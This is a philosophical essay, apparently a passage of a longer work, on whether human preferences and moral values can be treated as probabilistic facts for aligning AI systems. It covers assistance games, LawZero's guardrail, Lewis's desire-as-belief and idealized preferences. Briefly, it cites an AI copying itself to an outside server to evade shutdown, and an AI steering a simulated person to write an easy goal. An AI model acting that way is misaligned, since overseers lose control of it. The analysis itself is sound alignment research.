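"She wants the shrub kept" is a claim about a person, while "it is good to keep the shrub" and "the machine ought to keep the shrub" are claims about what is good and what ought to be done. In a garden, the owner's wish usually settles what a gardener ought to do, so the difference is easy to miss. But suppose she wants her neighbour's cat poisoned because it digs up her flower beds. Even if a machine were 99 percent sure that she wants this, and were right, poisoning the cat would still be wrong.

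Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, traces the problem to David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Methods that learn from people's choices start from facts about what people chose. A choice may reflect a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim or a misunderstanding of the options, and Spizzirri argues that no amount of further behavioural data can show which. That seems too strong, because whims and commitments are psychological facts and usually lead to different behaviour later. But it doesn't follow from such facts alone that a commitment deserves more weight than a whim.

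Assistance games assume that a person has a utility function and then estimate it. Spizzirri argues that this only moves the is-ought gap, because the assumption is a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice. But assistance games make two assumptions. The first, that a utility function fits the person's preferences, is an empirical claim that evidence can support or undermine. The second, that a machine should maximize that function, is normative, and observing the person more closely would not test it.

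### What the probability would be about

*Cognitivists* hold that moral judgements are beliefs, like beliefs about fungi. *Non-cognitivists* hold that they are attitudes, so that saying "it is good to keep the shrub" is closer to cheering for the shrub than to describing it. *Expressivism* is the best-known non-cognitivist view. Cognitivists disagree about what moral beliefs are about and whether any of them are true.

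| View | What "it is good to keep the shrub" does | Can a world model give it a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | Describes a moral fact that doesn't depend on the speaker | Yes, as a further fact about the world |
| Subjectivism | Reports that the speaker approves | Yes, as a fact about the speaker |
| Error theory | Attributes a goodness that nothing has | Yes, and it should be near zero |
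| Expressivism | Expresses the speaker's approval | Not directly, though "the speaker approves" has one |

If subjectivism is right, claims about goodness are claims about people, so the reduction covers them too. The drawback is that "it would be good to poison the cat" is then true when the woman says it and false when her neighbour does.

Cognitivists can point out that people reason with moral sentences as they do with factual ones. People infer, for example, that if poisoning cats is wrong, then paying somebody to poison one is wrong too, and it isn't obvious how a mere expression of disapproval could follow the word "if". Michael Smith raises another difficulty for non-cognitivists, which concerns probability. A man can be only 20 percent sure that eating meat is wrong and also think that, if it is wrong, it is very wrong. His judgement has both a degree of confidence and a degree of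 importance, whereas a desire seems to have only a strength. Non-cognitivists reply that moral judgements move people to act in a way that ordinary factual beliefs don't, which is easier to explain if the judgements are attitudes.

### Who said that torture is wrong

Bengio and colleagues argue that their design does not have to settle whether moral claims can be true or false. Its contextualized statements must be true or false, but they say the system will record only that a certain person said "torture is wrong", and that everyone agrees such a record is true or false. They offer their accuracy argument only for determinate claims. If moral claims do have truth values, they do not promise that the system will converge on the moral truth, and they add that human scientists have no such guarantee either.

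This works well for the records but less well for the Explainer, which must propose "X is true" as one explanation whenever a source claims X. If "torture is wrong" counts as a claim about the world, the Predictor needs a variable for whether torture is wrong and must give it a probability. If the sentence only looks like a claim, as "red is the best color" does, there is no such variable. The reply doesn't settle this, so whoever builds the pipeline will have to decide.

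Even if the variable exists, the data may provide no evidence about its value. Suppose the Predictor starts with a probability of 0.5 that poisoning cats is wrong, and then reads that a large majority of people condemn it. If they would do so with probability 0.95 whether or not it is wrong, because of how their parents raised them, the probability stays at 0.5. If they would do so with probability 0.95 if it is wrong and only 0.3 if it isn't, the probability rises to 0.76. LawZero's argument that facts usually help cause what people say may not extend to morals, since philosophers disagree about whether an act's wrongness, as distinct from the pain and fear the act causes, ever leads anyone to condemn it. We also can't measure how likely people would be to condemn poisoning cats if it weren't wrong, because we can't observe a world just like this one in which it is fine.

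The Predictor could still predict very accurately which people condemn cat-poisoning and what would change their minds. It could give a user who wanted moral advice a good survey of opinion and the factual consequences of each option.

### What the guardrail takes for granted

Bengio and colleagues say that choosing which event the guardrail treats as harmful is a normative decision that people should make. They think a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their own definition doesn't have to meet that standard because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis.

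In the first of their three examples, the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by copying itself to an outside server. In the second, economic, computational or political resources are concentrated in a single actor beyond a specified threshold. In the third, a chatbot causes severe mental-health harm to some number of users who were healthy at the start.

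These all describe things that could happen, so "this event will occur" can be true or false once somebody has defined "meaningfully" and "severe". The value judgement is in choosing these events. A concentration of resources could result from a coup or from a public agency buying most of a country's vaccines during an epidemic, and a low enough threshold would include both. The Predictor can estimate how likely each is, but its estimates don't show that people should want to prevent them.

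The design includes other value judgements besides the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues describe the acceptable level of remaining risk as a normative choice. They also assume that withholding an answer is the conservative option, and say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. For example, a doctor who asks for the dose of an antidote could lose a patient if the system stays silent. Setting a threshold for such a case requires weighing a death that an answer causes against one that silence allows, and people disagree about whether the two are equally bad.

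Spreading the probability over several readings of "harm" protects only against misunderstanding the designers, and doesn't remove these judgements. Suppose the designers never thought of animals and wrote a definition that, on every plausible reading, covers only human beings. The guardrail would correctly estimate that poisoning the cat carries almost no risk of harm in that sense. If the designers tried to prevent this by defining harm as "anything seriously wrong", they would again have a variable that the accuracy argument may not cover.

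### Lewis's test of desire as belief

Another way to give "the probability that it is good" a meaning is to suppose that being confident that something is good is the same as wanting it, or at least goes with wanting it in any rational person. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, notes that people on opposite sides of the dispute have reasons to say so. Expressivists may hold that believing a thing good is just a way of valuing it. *Anti-Humeans*, who reject Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without a separate desire, may hold that the belief itself plays the role of the desire.

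Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988) describes the best sort of case for the anti-Humean. A philosophy department must hire either Neiss, your kind and sensible old friend, or Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane against all your inclinations, because you believe that hiring him would be good. Lewis replies that you had a desire to hire the better candidate all along, but a cold one, without the enthusiasm you feel for working with your friend. In the sequel, *Desire as belief II* (1999, first published in 1996), he sums up his view as the claim that our actions serve our values according to our credences, or degrees of belief.

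To test the opposing view, Lewis wrote it as an equation. Let A be the statement that the woman's shrub survives, and G the statement that it is good that the shrub survives. P(G) is the probability she gives to G. V(A) is how desirable she finds A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and we calculate it as

V(A) = Σ_w P(w | A) u(w).

Here *w* runs over complete outcomes and u(w) is the value she puts on each. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that V(A) = P(G) in every rational state of mind. Williams sets out the simplest version of the refutation, which runs as follows:

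1. Suppose she learns that the shrub has survived. V(A) was already an average over only those outcomes in which it survives, so the news leaves V(A) unchanged.
2. The thesis has to hold after the news as well as before it, so P(G) must not change either. Hence P(G | A) = P(G), which means that A and G are independent.
3. This has to be true in every rational state of mind, including the one she is in after learning "A or G". But learning "A or G" destroys the independence.

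For example, suppose she is abroad and gives the shrub a 50 percent chance of surviving. She is 60 percent confident that its survival would be good, and values survival at 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't. A friend she trusts completely tells her only that the shrub has survived, or that its survival would be good, or both.

| Has it survived? | Is its survival good? | Before | After the friend's remark |
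|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Yes | No | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| No | No | 0.2 | 0 |

Before the remark, P(G) and V(A) are both 0.6, as the thesis requires. Afterwards P(G) is 0.75, but V(A) is still 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6, because the remark rules out no possibility in which the shrub survives. She is now more confident that its survival would be good, but she doesn't want it any more than before. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that replacing the equation with a rough match or a fixed proportion doesn't help, because P(G) and V(A) can differ by a lot, and either can be the larger.

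### Replies to Lewis

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. This is consistent with decision theory, and he thinks both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept it. In the example, the expected goodness of the shrub's survival and the strength of her desire for it are both 0.6 before and after the friend's remark. Williams adds that some anti-Humeans will want more, because on Broome's account the value judgements that determine desire are about complete outcomes. People usually feel moved by narrower thoughts, such as that it would be good to give this money to charity.

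In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), Byrne and Hájek prove a stronger version of Lewis's result and then suggest how an anti-Humean might avoid it. One way is to replace Lewis's measure of desire, V(A), which measures how welcome the news of A would be. Learning that the woman had bought fungicide would be bad news, since it suggests that the shrub is ill, even though buying it may be the best thing she could do for the shrub. *Causal decision theory* instead counts only what an action would cause. On that measure, learning A may change how desirable A is, so the first step of the refutation fails.

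Williams answers that the refutation also works in several versions of causal decision theory, for instance when the person knows the objective chances. He objects on other grounds to the one version that blocks it. He would rather question whether a person can always learn a plain fact without changing her judgements of value. Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the refutation may apply only to extremely idealized agents, or that decision theory may be unable to express the anti-Humean's view.

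Hájek and Pettit question Lewis's assumption that the statement G stays the same while the woman's state of mind changes. If "good" means roughly "approved of by me, as I am now", the content of G shifts with her attitudes, and the proof no longer applies. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because nothing would then make G a claim about objective goodness. Another difficulty is that if the woman calls the poisoning good and her neighbour denies it, each is only reporting an attitude and they don't contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that somebody has made a mistake, which gives them something to argue about.

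Others think the proof itself is faulty. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) attacks the assumption that learning A leaves its desirability unchanged. In the decision theory Lewis used, desirability is a kind of news value, and something you already know has no news value. The paper still rejects the simple thesis on other grounds, but defends versions with many levels of goodness, provided that the content of statements about value can shift. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that, by Lewis's own principles, the proof is unsound.

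### Why the result doesn't reach the machine's beliefs about her

Lewis's equation links an agent's desires to that same agent's beliefs about what is good. A machine's belief that the woman wants the shrub kept is about someone else, so the machine's own desires don't have to match it. If the friend told the machine that the shrub has survived or that she wants it to, the machine could raise its probability that she wants the shrub kept from 0.6 to 0.75, as it would for any other fact.

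The machine in an assistance game acts on its beliefs about the human, but it sets the value of an option equal to the option's expected value to her, rather than to the probability that she wants it. This expected value has the same form as Broome's expected goodness, with "good for her" in place of "good".

The theorem may still matter for interpreting what she says. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* notes that G could also mean "the shrub's survival would satisfy her desires", and that Lewis's argument, if it succeeds, refutes that version as well. If a machine asked her how sure she is that she would be glad of roses, it might be wrong to use the percentage she gives as the strength of her wish, because the two could differ even if she were perfectly rational.

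### Doubt about facts and doubt about morals

Suppose the woman asks the gardener to trim her hedge, which is worth 5 to her. There is a 10 percent chance that the hedge contains a nest of chicks, and everyone agrees that killing them would be as bad as losing 100. The expected value of trimming is 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5, so the gardener should leave the hedge alone or look inside first. Now suppose there is certainly a nest, but the gardener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that killing the chicks is that bad and a 90 percent chance that it doesn't matter at all. The expected value is again −5. Should he treat the two cases alike?

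William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty* that he should, at least when the rival moral theories assign values that we can compare. A person should then weight the value each theory assigns by the probability that the theory is true, just as he would weight possible states of the hedge by their probabilities. When the theories only rank the options, they recommend something closer to a voting rule. Comparing values is often the hard part, as it was for the two possible wishes in the garden. A theory that gives the chick's death a value of −100 could equally well give it −1,000 if all its other values were also multiplied by ten, and neither scale is obviously the right one for comparison with a rival theory.

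Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject the analogy. Harman thinks that what a person ought to do doesn't depend on his moral beliefs, and that a sincere but false moral view doesn't excuse him. If the deaths of chicks matter, the gardener who trims the hedge does wrong, however unlikely he thought it was that they matter, while a gardener who didn't know about the nest may be blameless. Weatherson adds that someone who checks for a nest does so because he cares about chicks, while someone who spares them only because a theory he doubts might be true seems to care about being in the right, which is less attractive. Weighing moral theories in this way also leads to a regress, since the gardener may be unsure whether to do it and then needs a rule for handling that doubt.

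Much of the disagreement is about whether a moral "ought" has to be something that a person unsure of what is right can follow. "Do what is actually right" doesn't help the gardener. But the rule of weighing theories is itself a moral view that might be mistaken, so he would still risk being wrong if he adopted it.

For a machine, the dispute is partly about where the 10 percent probability would come from. If the designers treat moral claims as neither true nor false, the Predictor cannot assign a probability to them, and the designers would have to include harm to the chicks in the definition of harm. If they instead give the Predictor a variable for whether chicks matter, the probability it assigns may depend heavily on its prior. An assistance-game machine avoids the question by estimating only what the woman values, so it protects the chicks if she cares about them and otherwise trims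 the hedge.

### Whose wishes the machine should serve

Suppose a world model has no uncertainty left about people. It includes the facts that a woman wants a cat poisoned and that her neighbour wants it kept alive, and it correctly predicts what both will do. Two engineers connect copies of this model to identical machines. One writes the woman's objective, θ, into the payoff, and the other uses the neighbour's. The machines assign the same probabilities to everything, but one puts out poison and the other clears it away.

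The world model does not contain the instruction to serve a particular person's θ. An objectivist might try to include it as the statement "this machine ought to serve the neighbour". But even if the model gave that statement a probability of 0.95, the machine would still need a rule to do what it probably ought to do, and an engineer would have to write that rule. The same is true of the statement "its designers meant it to serve the neighbour", which is an ordinary factual claim about people and much easier to check.

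A defender of the reduction can accept this without giving up much. A botanist who knows everything about a fungus may not care whether the shrub lives, but that doesn't make facts about fungi a special kind of fact. The reduction was a claim about uncertainty, and the missing instruction isn't something the machine is uncertain of. But the account of how to turn LawZero's Predictor into Russell's machine does change. The extra rule was to choose actions "by their expected value to the human", and the words "the human" already involve a choice of person. They also leave open whether the machine should serve her wishes as they are or as they would be after more thought, and how much other people's wishes should count. Similarly, in LawZero's own design, the designers have to specify the harmful event before the guardrail can use any of the Predictor's probabilities.

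## What a person would want after reflection

Suppose the designers decide that the machine should serve only the woman with the garden. She asks it to dig up the shrub because her dog eats the berries and she thinks they are poisonous, but they are harmless. If the machine digs, it does what she asked, but she would not have made the request if she had known the berries were safe.

Almost everyone would agree that the machine should tell her about the berries. Many philosophers go much further and hold that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she were well informed and had thought things through. This is her *idealized preference*. This preference may never have caused anything she has said or done, so a machine may not be able to find it with the methods it uses to infer hidden causes of her behaviour.

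### Ideal advisers

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) explains, the person must consider all the available relevant information and bring it to mind vividly. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would fade under this treatment. The woman's desire to be rid of a harmless shrub might well fade.

Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt's test needs only established facts, while Peter Railton imagines a person who is fully informed about himself and his circumstances and reasons without error. Railton then asks what this person would want his actual self to want, which can differ from what he would want for himself. A woman who knew everything about fungi might enjoy treating the shrub with her own hands, but she would want her actual, ignorant self to hire somebody.

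Michael Smith also treats the improved self as an adviser. In an example he uses, a squash player has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent. If the player were fully rational, he would cross the court and shake hands. But his fully rational self, knowing how angry he is, would advise him to walk away. Smith expects all fully rational people to agree in the end, which the other two accounts don't require.

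Full-information theories define a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed. Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to two intuitions, that a person's good should have some connection with what motivates her and that her informed motives are better than her uninformed ones.

### Proposals for machines

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests giving a very powerful AI the aim of finding out and carrying out what humankind would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Much of the paper is about how to work this out for a single person. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition* is for box B.

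It is easy to work out what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond is, because knowing that would hardly change him. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we ask what AI system he would want someone to build. He would need years of education to answer, and his answer could depend on how those years went. Yudkowsky offers three measures of the difficulty, which he admits are rough. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how far the wish contradicts itself. For example, a man might refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now.

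In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state such a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a procedure that would find the right goal instead of specifying the goal itself. Christiano's procedure is a mathematical definition of a simulated person who sits in a virtual room with enormous computing power, thinks for as long as she needs, and then writes down a utility function for the AI to maximize. The simulation would take too much computing power to run, so the AI would have to reason about its output, as mathematicians reason about programs they can't run to the end. Christiano offered this as the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to a terrible outcome, not as a solution to the problem of controlling AI.

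In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the utility U(w) of a world *w* is how good its author would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection, and the AI should choose the action *a* that maximizes the expected value of U(w) given do(a). The notation do(a) comes from the mathematics of cause and effect, which also helps to show what kind of thing an idealized preference is.

### Two essays about the shrub

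Suppose we measure the woman's wish on a scale from 0, where she definitely wants a lawn, to 1, where she definitely wants to keep the shrub. At 0.5 she is torn. She now stands at 0.2, and there are two essays she might read. Essay A praises old shrubs and moves her half of the way from her present view to 1. Essay B praises open lawns and moves her half of the way to 0. If *v* is her view before reading, then

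f_A(v) = (1 + v) / 2 and f_B(v) = v / 2.

If she reads essay A first, she goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, so she ends up wanting a lawn. If she reads essay B first, she goes from 0.2 to 0.1 and then to 0.55, so she ends up wanting to keep the shrub. Each essay has more effect when she reads it second, because the first one has left her further from its conclusion.

From a starting view of v, she ends at (1 + v)/4 if she reads A first and at 1/2 + v/4 if she reads B first. The second figure is always 0.25 higher. The first is never above 0.5 and the second is never below it, so the order of reading, not her starting view, determines which side of 0.5 she ends on.

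### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three kinds. Questions of *association* are about which things tend to occur together. Questions of *intervention* are about what would happen if someone made a change, and Pearl marks such a change with the symbol "do". *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen.

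Suppose everyone in a town has read both essays. Half of the town's gardeners started at 0.8 and half at 0.2. Essay A first appeared in a magazine for plant lovers, so 90 percent of the gardeners who started at 0.8 read it before the other essay, but only 10 percent of those who started at 0.2 did.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Where do people who happened to read A first end up, on average? | 0.435, against 0.565 for those who read B first |
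| Intervention | Where would people end up if the town made everyone read A first? | 0.375, against 0.625 if everyone read B first |
| Counterfactual | This woman read B first and ended at 0.55. Where would she be if she had read A first? | 0.3 |

The association understates the effect of the order by about half, because the people who read A first were already mostly plant lovers. Randomly assigning the order would correct for this. The counterfactual answer goes further by using her actual endpoint of 0.55 to work out her starting view of 0.2, then running the model forward with A first. The town-wide average of 0.375 would be the wrong answer for her.

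Experiments don't always settle counterfactual questions. Suppose half of the gardeners who have read a certain essay want to keep their shrubs, and so do half of those who haven't. The essay may have no effect on anyone, or it may reverse every reader's opinion, turning equal numbers for and against their shrubs. A trial would give the same result in both cases, however many gardeners took part. But if a woman has read the essay and wants to keep her shrub, she would have wanted to keep it anyway in the first case, but not in the second.

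Scientist AI is meant to handle such questions, since Fornasiere and colleagues want it to build causal models of what is and what might have been. A Predictor that knew how essays affect this particular woman could predict where she would end up after reading them in either order.

### A hidden cause and a hypothetical endpoint

Her present wish is an ordinary latent variable. It causes her to water the shrub or complain about it, and a machine can infer it from those actions. The view she would hold after reading both essays depends on her present wish, the essays and their order. If she never reads them, that view has no effects from which a machine could infer it.

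Her behaviour is therefore evidence of the view she would end up with only insofar as it reveals her present view and how she responds to arguments. A machine could watch her garden until it was certain that she is at 0.2 now and still have no idea what her view would be after she read the essays.

The basic assistance game assumes that the human knows θ and acts on it. If the designers meant θ to be her idealized preference, the likelihoods would be wrong, because she acts on her current view. When she asks for the shrub to go, the machine would take the request as evidence that she would want it gone after reflection, even though she would keep it if she read B and then A. The machine would also have less reason to defer to her, because the off-switch result depends on her knowing what the action is worth.

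A defender of the reduction can reply that science is full of facts about things that never happen. A glass that stays on its shelf for fifty years would have broken if somebody had dropped it, and a physicist can give that statement a probability. Likewise, for a procedure of reflection *p* and the endpoint E_p to which it would lead her,

P(E_p | D) = Σ P(τ | D) P(E_p | τ, D), summed over every world theory τ.

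This is correct, and it means a world model could represent idealized preferences. But the formula needs a value for *p*. The statement about the glass needs one too, because whether a glass breaks depends on the height of the fall and on the floor. We usually know which fall is relevant, since we are asking about this table and these tiles. In the woman's case, nobody has specified which essays she should imagine reading, or in what order.

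If a person is going to read two essays tomorrow and the machine doesn't know which is on top of the pile, one half may be a good probability for either order. But if she is never going to read them, the machine can't treat the order as one more unknown, because there is no fact about which she reads first. The one half is then a weight that somebody chose.

Christiano's proposal avoids this by fixing the room, the simulated person and the rules in advance. The output of a fully specified program is a definite mathematical fact, and being uncertain about it is like being uncertain about a distant digit of π. Someone still has to specify the program, however. One participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the idea, also worried that the AI could influence what the simulated person writes without any direct contact. If she thinks about what the AI will do with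 her answer, the AI's policy affects her deliberation, and the AI might adopt a policy that leads her to write down a goal that is easy to maximize.

### Does more reflection remove the dependence?

The order of the essays matters much less when the arguments are weak. If each essay moves her a fraction *s* of the way towards its conclusion, her final views under the two orders differ by s². The gap is 0.25 when *s* is one half and 0.01 when *s* is one tenth. But people who reflect for a long time meet many arguments, so small effects of order could add up.

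| What she reads | Gap between starting with A and starting with B |
|---|---|
| One strong essay on each side (*s* = 0.5) | 0.25 |
| One weak essay on each side (*s* = 0.1) | 0.01 |
| Ten weak essays on each side, alternating | 0.05 |
| Ten weak essays on one side, then ten on the other | 0.42 |

So reading more can widen the gap, and alternating between the sides keeps it small. That might be a reason to prefer alternating, but it concerns fairness or good habits of thought and doesn't show what she wants.

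Rereading the two strong essays in turn for years doesn't settle her view either. Her starting view gradually stops mattering, but she ends up near 2/3 each time she finishes A and near 1/3 each time she finishes B, so her final view depends on when she stops.

The model is deliberately simple and does not measure how strongly real arguments move real people. A reader who remembers both essays and compares them might reach the same view whichever one comes first. But the model shows that there can be two endpoints even with complete information about the arguments, the reader and the effects of each essay.

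### Advisers who have lived every life

Critics of full-information theories raise a similar problem about the adviser. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) starts from choices, such as the one between a religious and a secular life, where each path would change what the person values. Norlin's (1995) review of the article contrasts a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person must already be a certain kind of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that she would have no settled personality from which to prefer one.

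Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible. He adds that the objection applies only if the adviser must know everything about the person's options. An account that required her to know everything the person is capable of knowing, and no more, might avoid it.

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable. He argues that if some experiences teach things that nobody can learn in any other way, the adviser would have to live each possible life to know what it is like. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she can't experience a quiet village life as somebody who has never left the village does, because she remembers being a concert pianist. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she ends up with verdicts from different points of view, which may conflict.

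*Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary and critique of Sobel's paper, replies that the argument requires an adviser who never makes a mistake. Any moral theory would fail that standard, because we can always construct cases too hard for it to judge. A commenter there suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her. The same could be true of the lawn and the shrub.

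Velleman objects to Brandt's test because the same facts can have more than one accurate and vivid presentation, and each may move a person differently. A fair account of the shrub could include both a photograph of it in flower and a chart of the water it uses. In the essay model, the form of presentation would be another setting that somebody has to choose.

Rosati also asks why the actual person should care what her adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are already among her motives, so a full-information account can include them.

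David Enoch, quoted by a commenter on Gwern's critique, raises a more basic problem. We replace the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, we would have no such reason to replace the battery. Informed-preference theories seem to face this problem. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* explains that satisfying informed preferences is supposed to constitute a person's welfare, not merely to be evidence of it. A machine that is unsure whether it rained can choose one instrument over another because it is more accurate. But if reflection makes it true that keeping the shrub is good for her, there is no independent fact that could make one order of reading more accurate than the other.

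### Where the procedure could come from

Carlsmith (2021) examines this problem in *On the limits of idealized values* as someone whose own best guess about what makes things valuable had been something like idealization. In one of his examples, a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If his idealized self has read everything, it has read the novel and is an egoist. The altruist could regard the novel as brainwashing or as a source of insight he lacks, and after reading it he would call it insight. He can predict all of this, but the prediction doesn't tell him whether to read the novel.

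Carlsmith considers three possible sources for the right procedure. The first is the facts alone, perhaps with the rule that the idealized self must know everything. He doubts this is enough. A being who knew everything might need a brain the size of a galaxy and want things the original person couldn't understand. And if ordinary knowledge can't settle which of two basic values matters more, perfect knowledge probably can't either.

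The second source is the person's present attitudes towards ways of reflecting. But she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about the shrub. And if her present attitudes are the final authority, she can't be wrong about which ways of reflecting are good. If a man would happily lock in his beliefs before hearing any objections, for example, his "idealized" self would have heard none.

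The third source is her idealized attitudes. Appealing to them is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what they are. Requiring that the procedure lead to a self who approves of it doesn't help, because brainwashing could pass that test. A man brainwashed into loving paperclips may be grateful for the process.

Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a slot reserved for its goal. An observer could learn the robot's values by reading the slot, without any account of idealization. The θ of an assistance game is a slot of this kind. If people are, as he puts it, a jumbled mess of values and habits, idealization produces a ranking rather than uncovering one that already existed.

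### Averaging, agreement and her own choice

One reply is to average over procedures. With equal weights, the two orders give (0.3 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.425, so the machine puts in the lawn. It would keep the shrub only if the designers gave the B-first order more than 80 percent of the weight. Averaging stops one arbitrary order from deciding everything, but the result then depends on the weights, which no evidence about the woman can correct. Carlsmith has a similar worry about letting idealized selves vote or negotiate, since somebody has to pick the voting rule.

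Another reply is to act only where the procedures agree. Carlsmith thinks this has some force. Even if his possible idealized selves disagree about a great deal, hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him. Yudkowsky's proposal is similarly cautious. Where the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. He would also let distant future selves veto things more easily than command them. If incomprehensibly wise versions of us would probably value cheesecake enormously, that is a decent reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with them.

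In the garden, the two orders of reading lead to different conclusions about the shrub, so a machine following this rule would leave it standing. That looks sensible, because removal is hard to undo. But the rule needs a list of procedures that count. If the list includes brainwashing, there will be no conclusion that all the procedures share. A list with only one order of reading would make agreement automatic. Choosing a reasonable list is probably easier than choosing a single winner, but someone still has to choose it, and also decide whether inaction should be the default when she has asked for a lawn.

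The third reply is to let her choose how, or whether, to reflect. She might want to read both essays in one sitting, talk to her neighbour, or skip the reading and have her lawn. Yudkowsky's formula includes the condition that the extrapolation should proceed as we would wish it to. He goes further for ordinary dealings between people. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering. He thinks a powerful AI needs different precautions, since granting Fred a disastrous wish after a warning may be little better than killing him.

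She still has reason to defer to reflection if she has no settled opinion. If most procedures would lead her to the same view, she gains by following it, and if they wouldn't, she loses nothing, because no view was better than another. But if she already loves the shrub, she could lose something she cares about because of the arbitrary order in which she read things.

An AI system can treat much of what a person would want after reflection as a matter of ordinary prediction. For any specified procedure for reflection, it can estimate what she would end up wanting. It can also estimate how much her views would vary across a given list of procedures, which procedure she would choose if asked, and whether she would regret the result. None of these estimates determines which procedure's outcome should count. A prediction of which procedure she would choose could settle that only if somebody had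 already accepted her present choice as the standard.

Carlsmith thinks the person herself can always decline to follow her idealized self. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith answered that this would be one more fact about himself, and that he would still have to choose how to respond to it. Suppose the woman decides to spend the weekend reading the two essays, and on Friday the machine correctly predicts that by Monday she will want to keep the shrub. On Friday she still asks for a lawn. Whether the machine should follow her request, act on its forecast, or wait until Monday depends on how much authority she and its designers have given to her later self.

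## Preferences that are constructed or change over time

The woman who asked for a lawn on Friday had a view that day, but sometimes people have no view until somebody asks for one. She may say yes when the gardener asks whether to keep the shrub, and also say yes when he asks whether to clear the corner it grows in. Psychologists call this a *constructed preference*, meaning one that people form when asked rather than retrieve from a stored ranking. The basic assistance game doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that θ existed before anyone asked.

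### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

- the *P bet*, with a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1;
- the *$ bet*, with a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

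The average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If the same values determined both answers, a student should ask more for the bet he chose. But 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet.

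The table shows how often the price contradicted the choice in each of the three experiments, calculated from the reported proportions.

| People | Price they named | Payoffs | Contradiction after choosing the P bet | Contradiction after choosing the $ bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

In the third experiment, which was small, each student had an individual session, played the bets on a roulette wheel and could win up to $8. The experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. The rules for selling made it best to name an honest price. Reversals were less frequent than in the first experiment, but they still followed more than half of the choices of a P bet.

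Carelessness doesn't explain this pattern well. In all three experiments, people chose the P bet slightly more often than the $ bet, yet usually put the higher price on the $ bet. If people made mistakes less than half the time, and equally often whichever bet they preferred, the bet that more people preferred would be favored more often in both tasks. The students in the first experiment also didn't seem indifferent. On a four-point scale, they rated the strength of their preference for a P bet at 3.10 on average when they later contradicted it and 3.06 when they didn't.

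Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that the two tasks draw on different information. Somebody naming a price starts from the amount he could win and adjusts downwards, but not far enough, so the $ bet gets a high price. Somebody choosing between bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this. Differences in the amount people could lose correlated with their choices (0.82) but had no effect on their prices. The ratio between the amounts they could win correlated with their prices (0.55) but not with their choices (−0.03).

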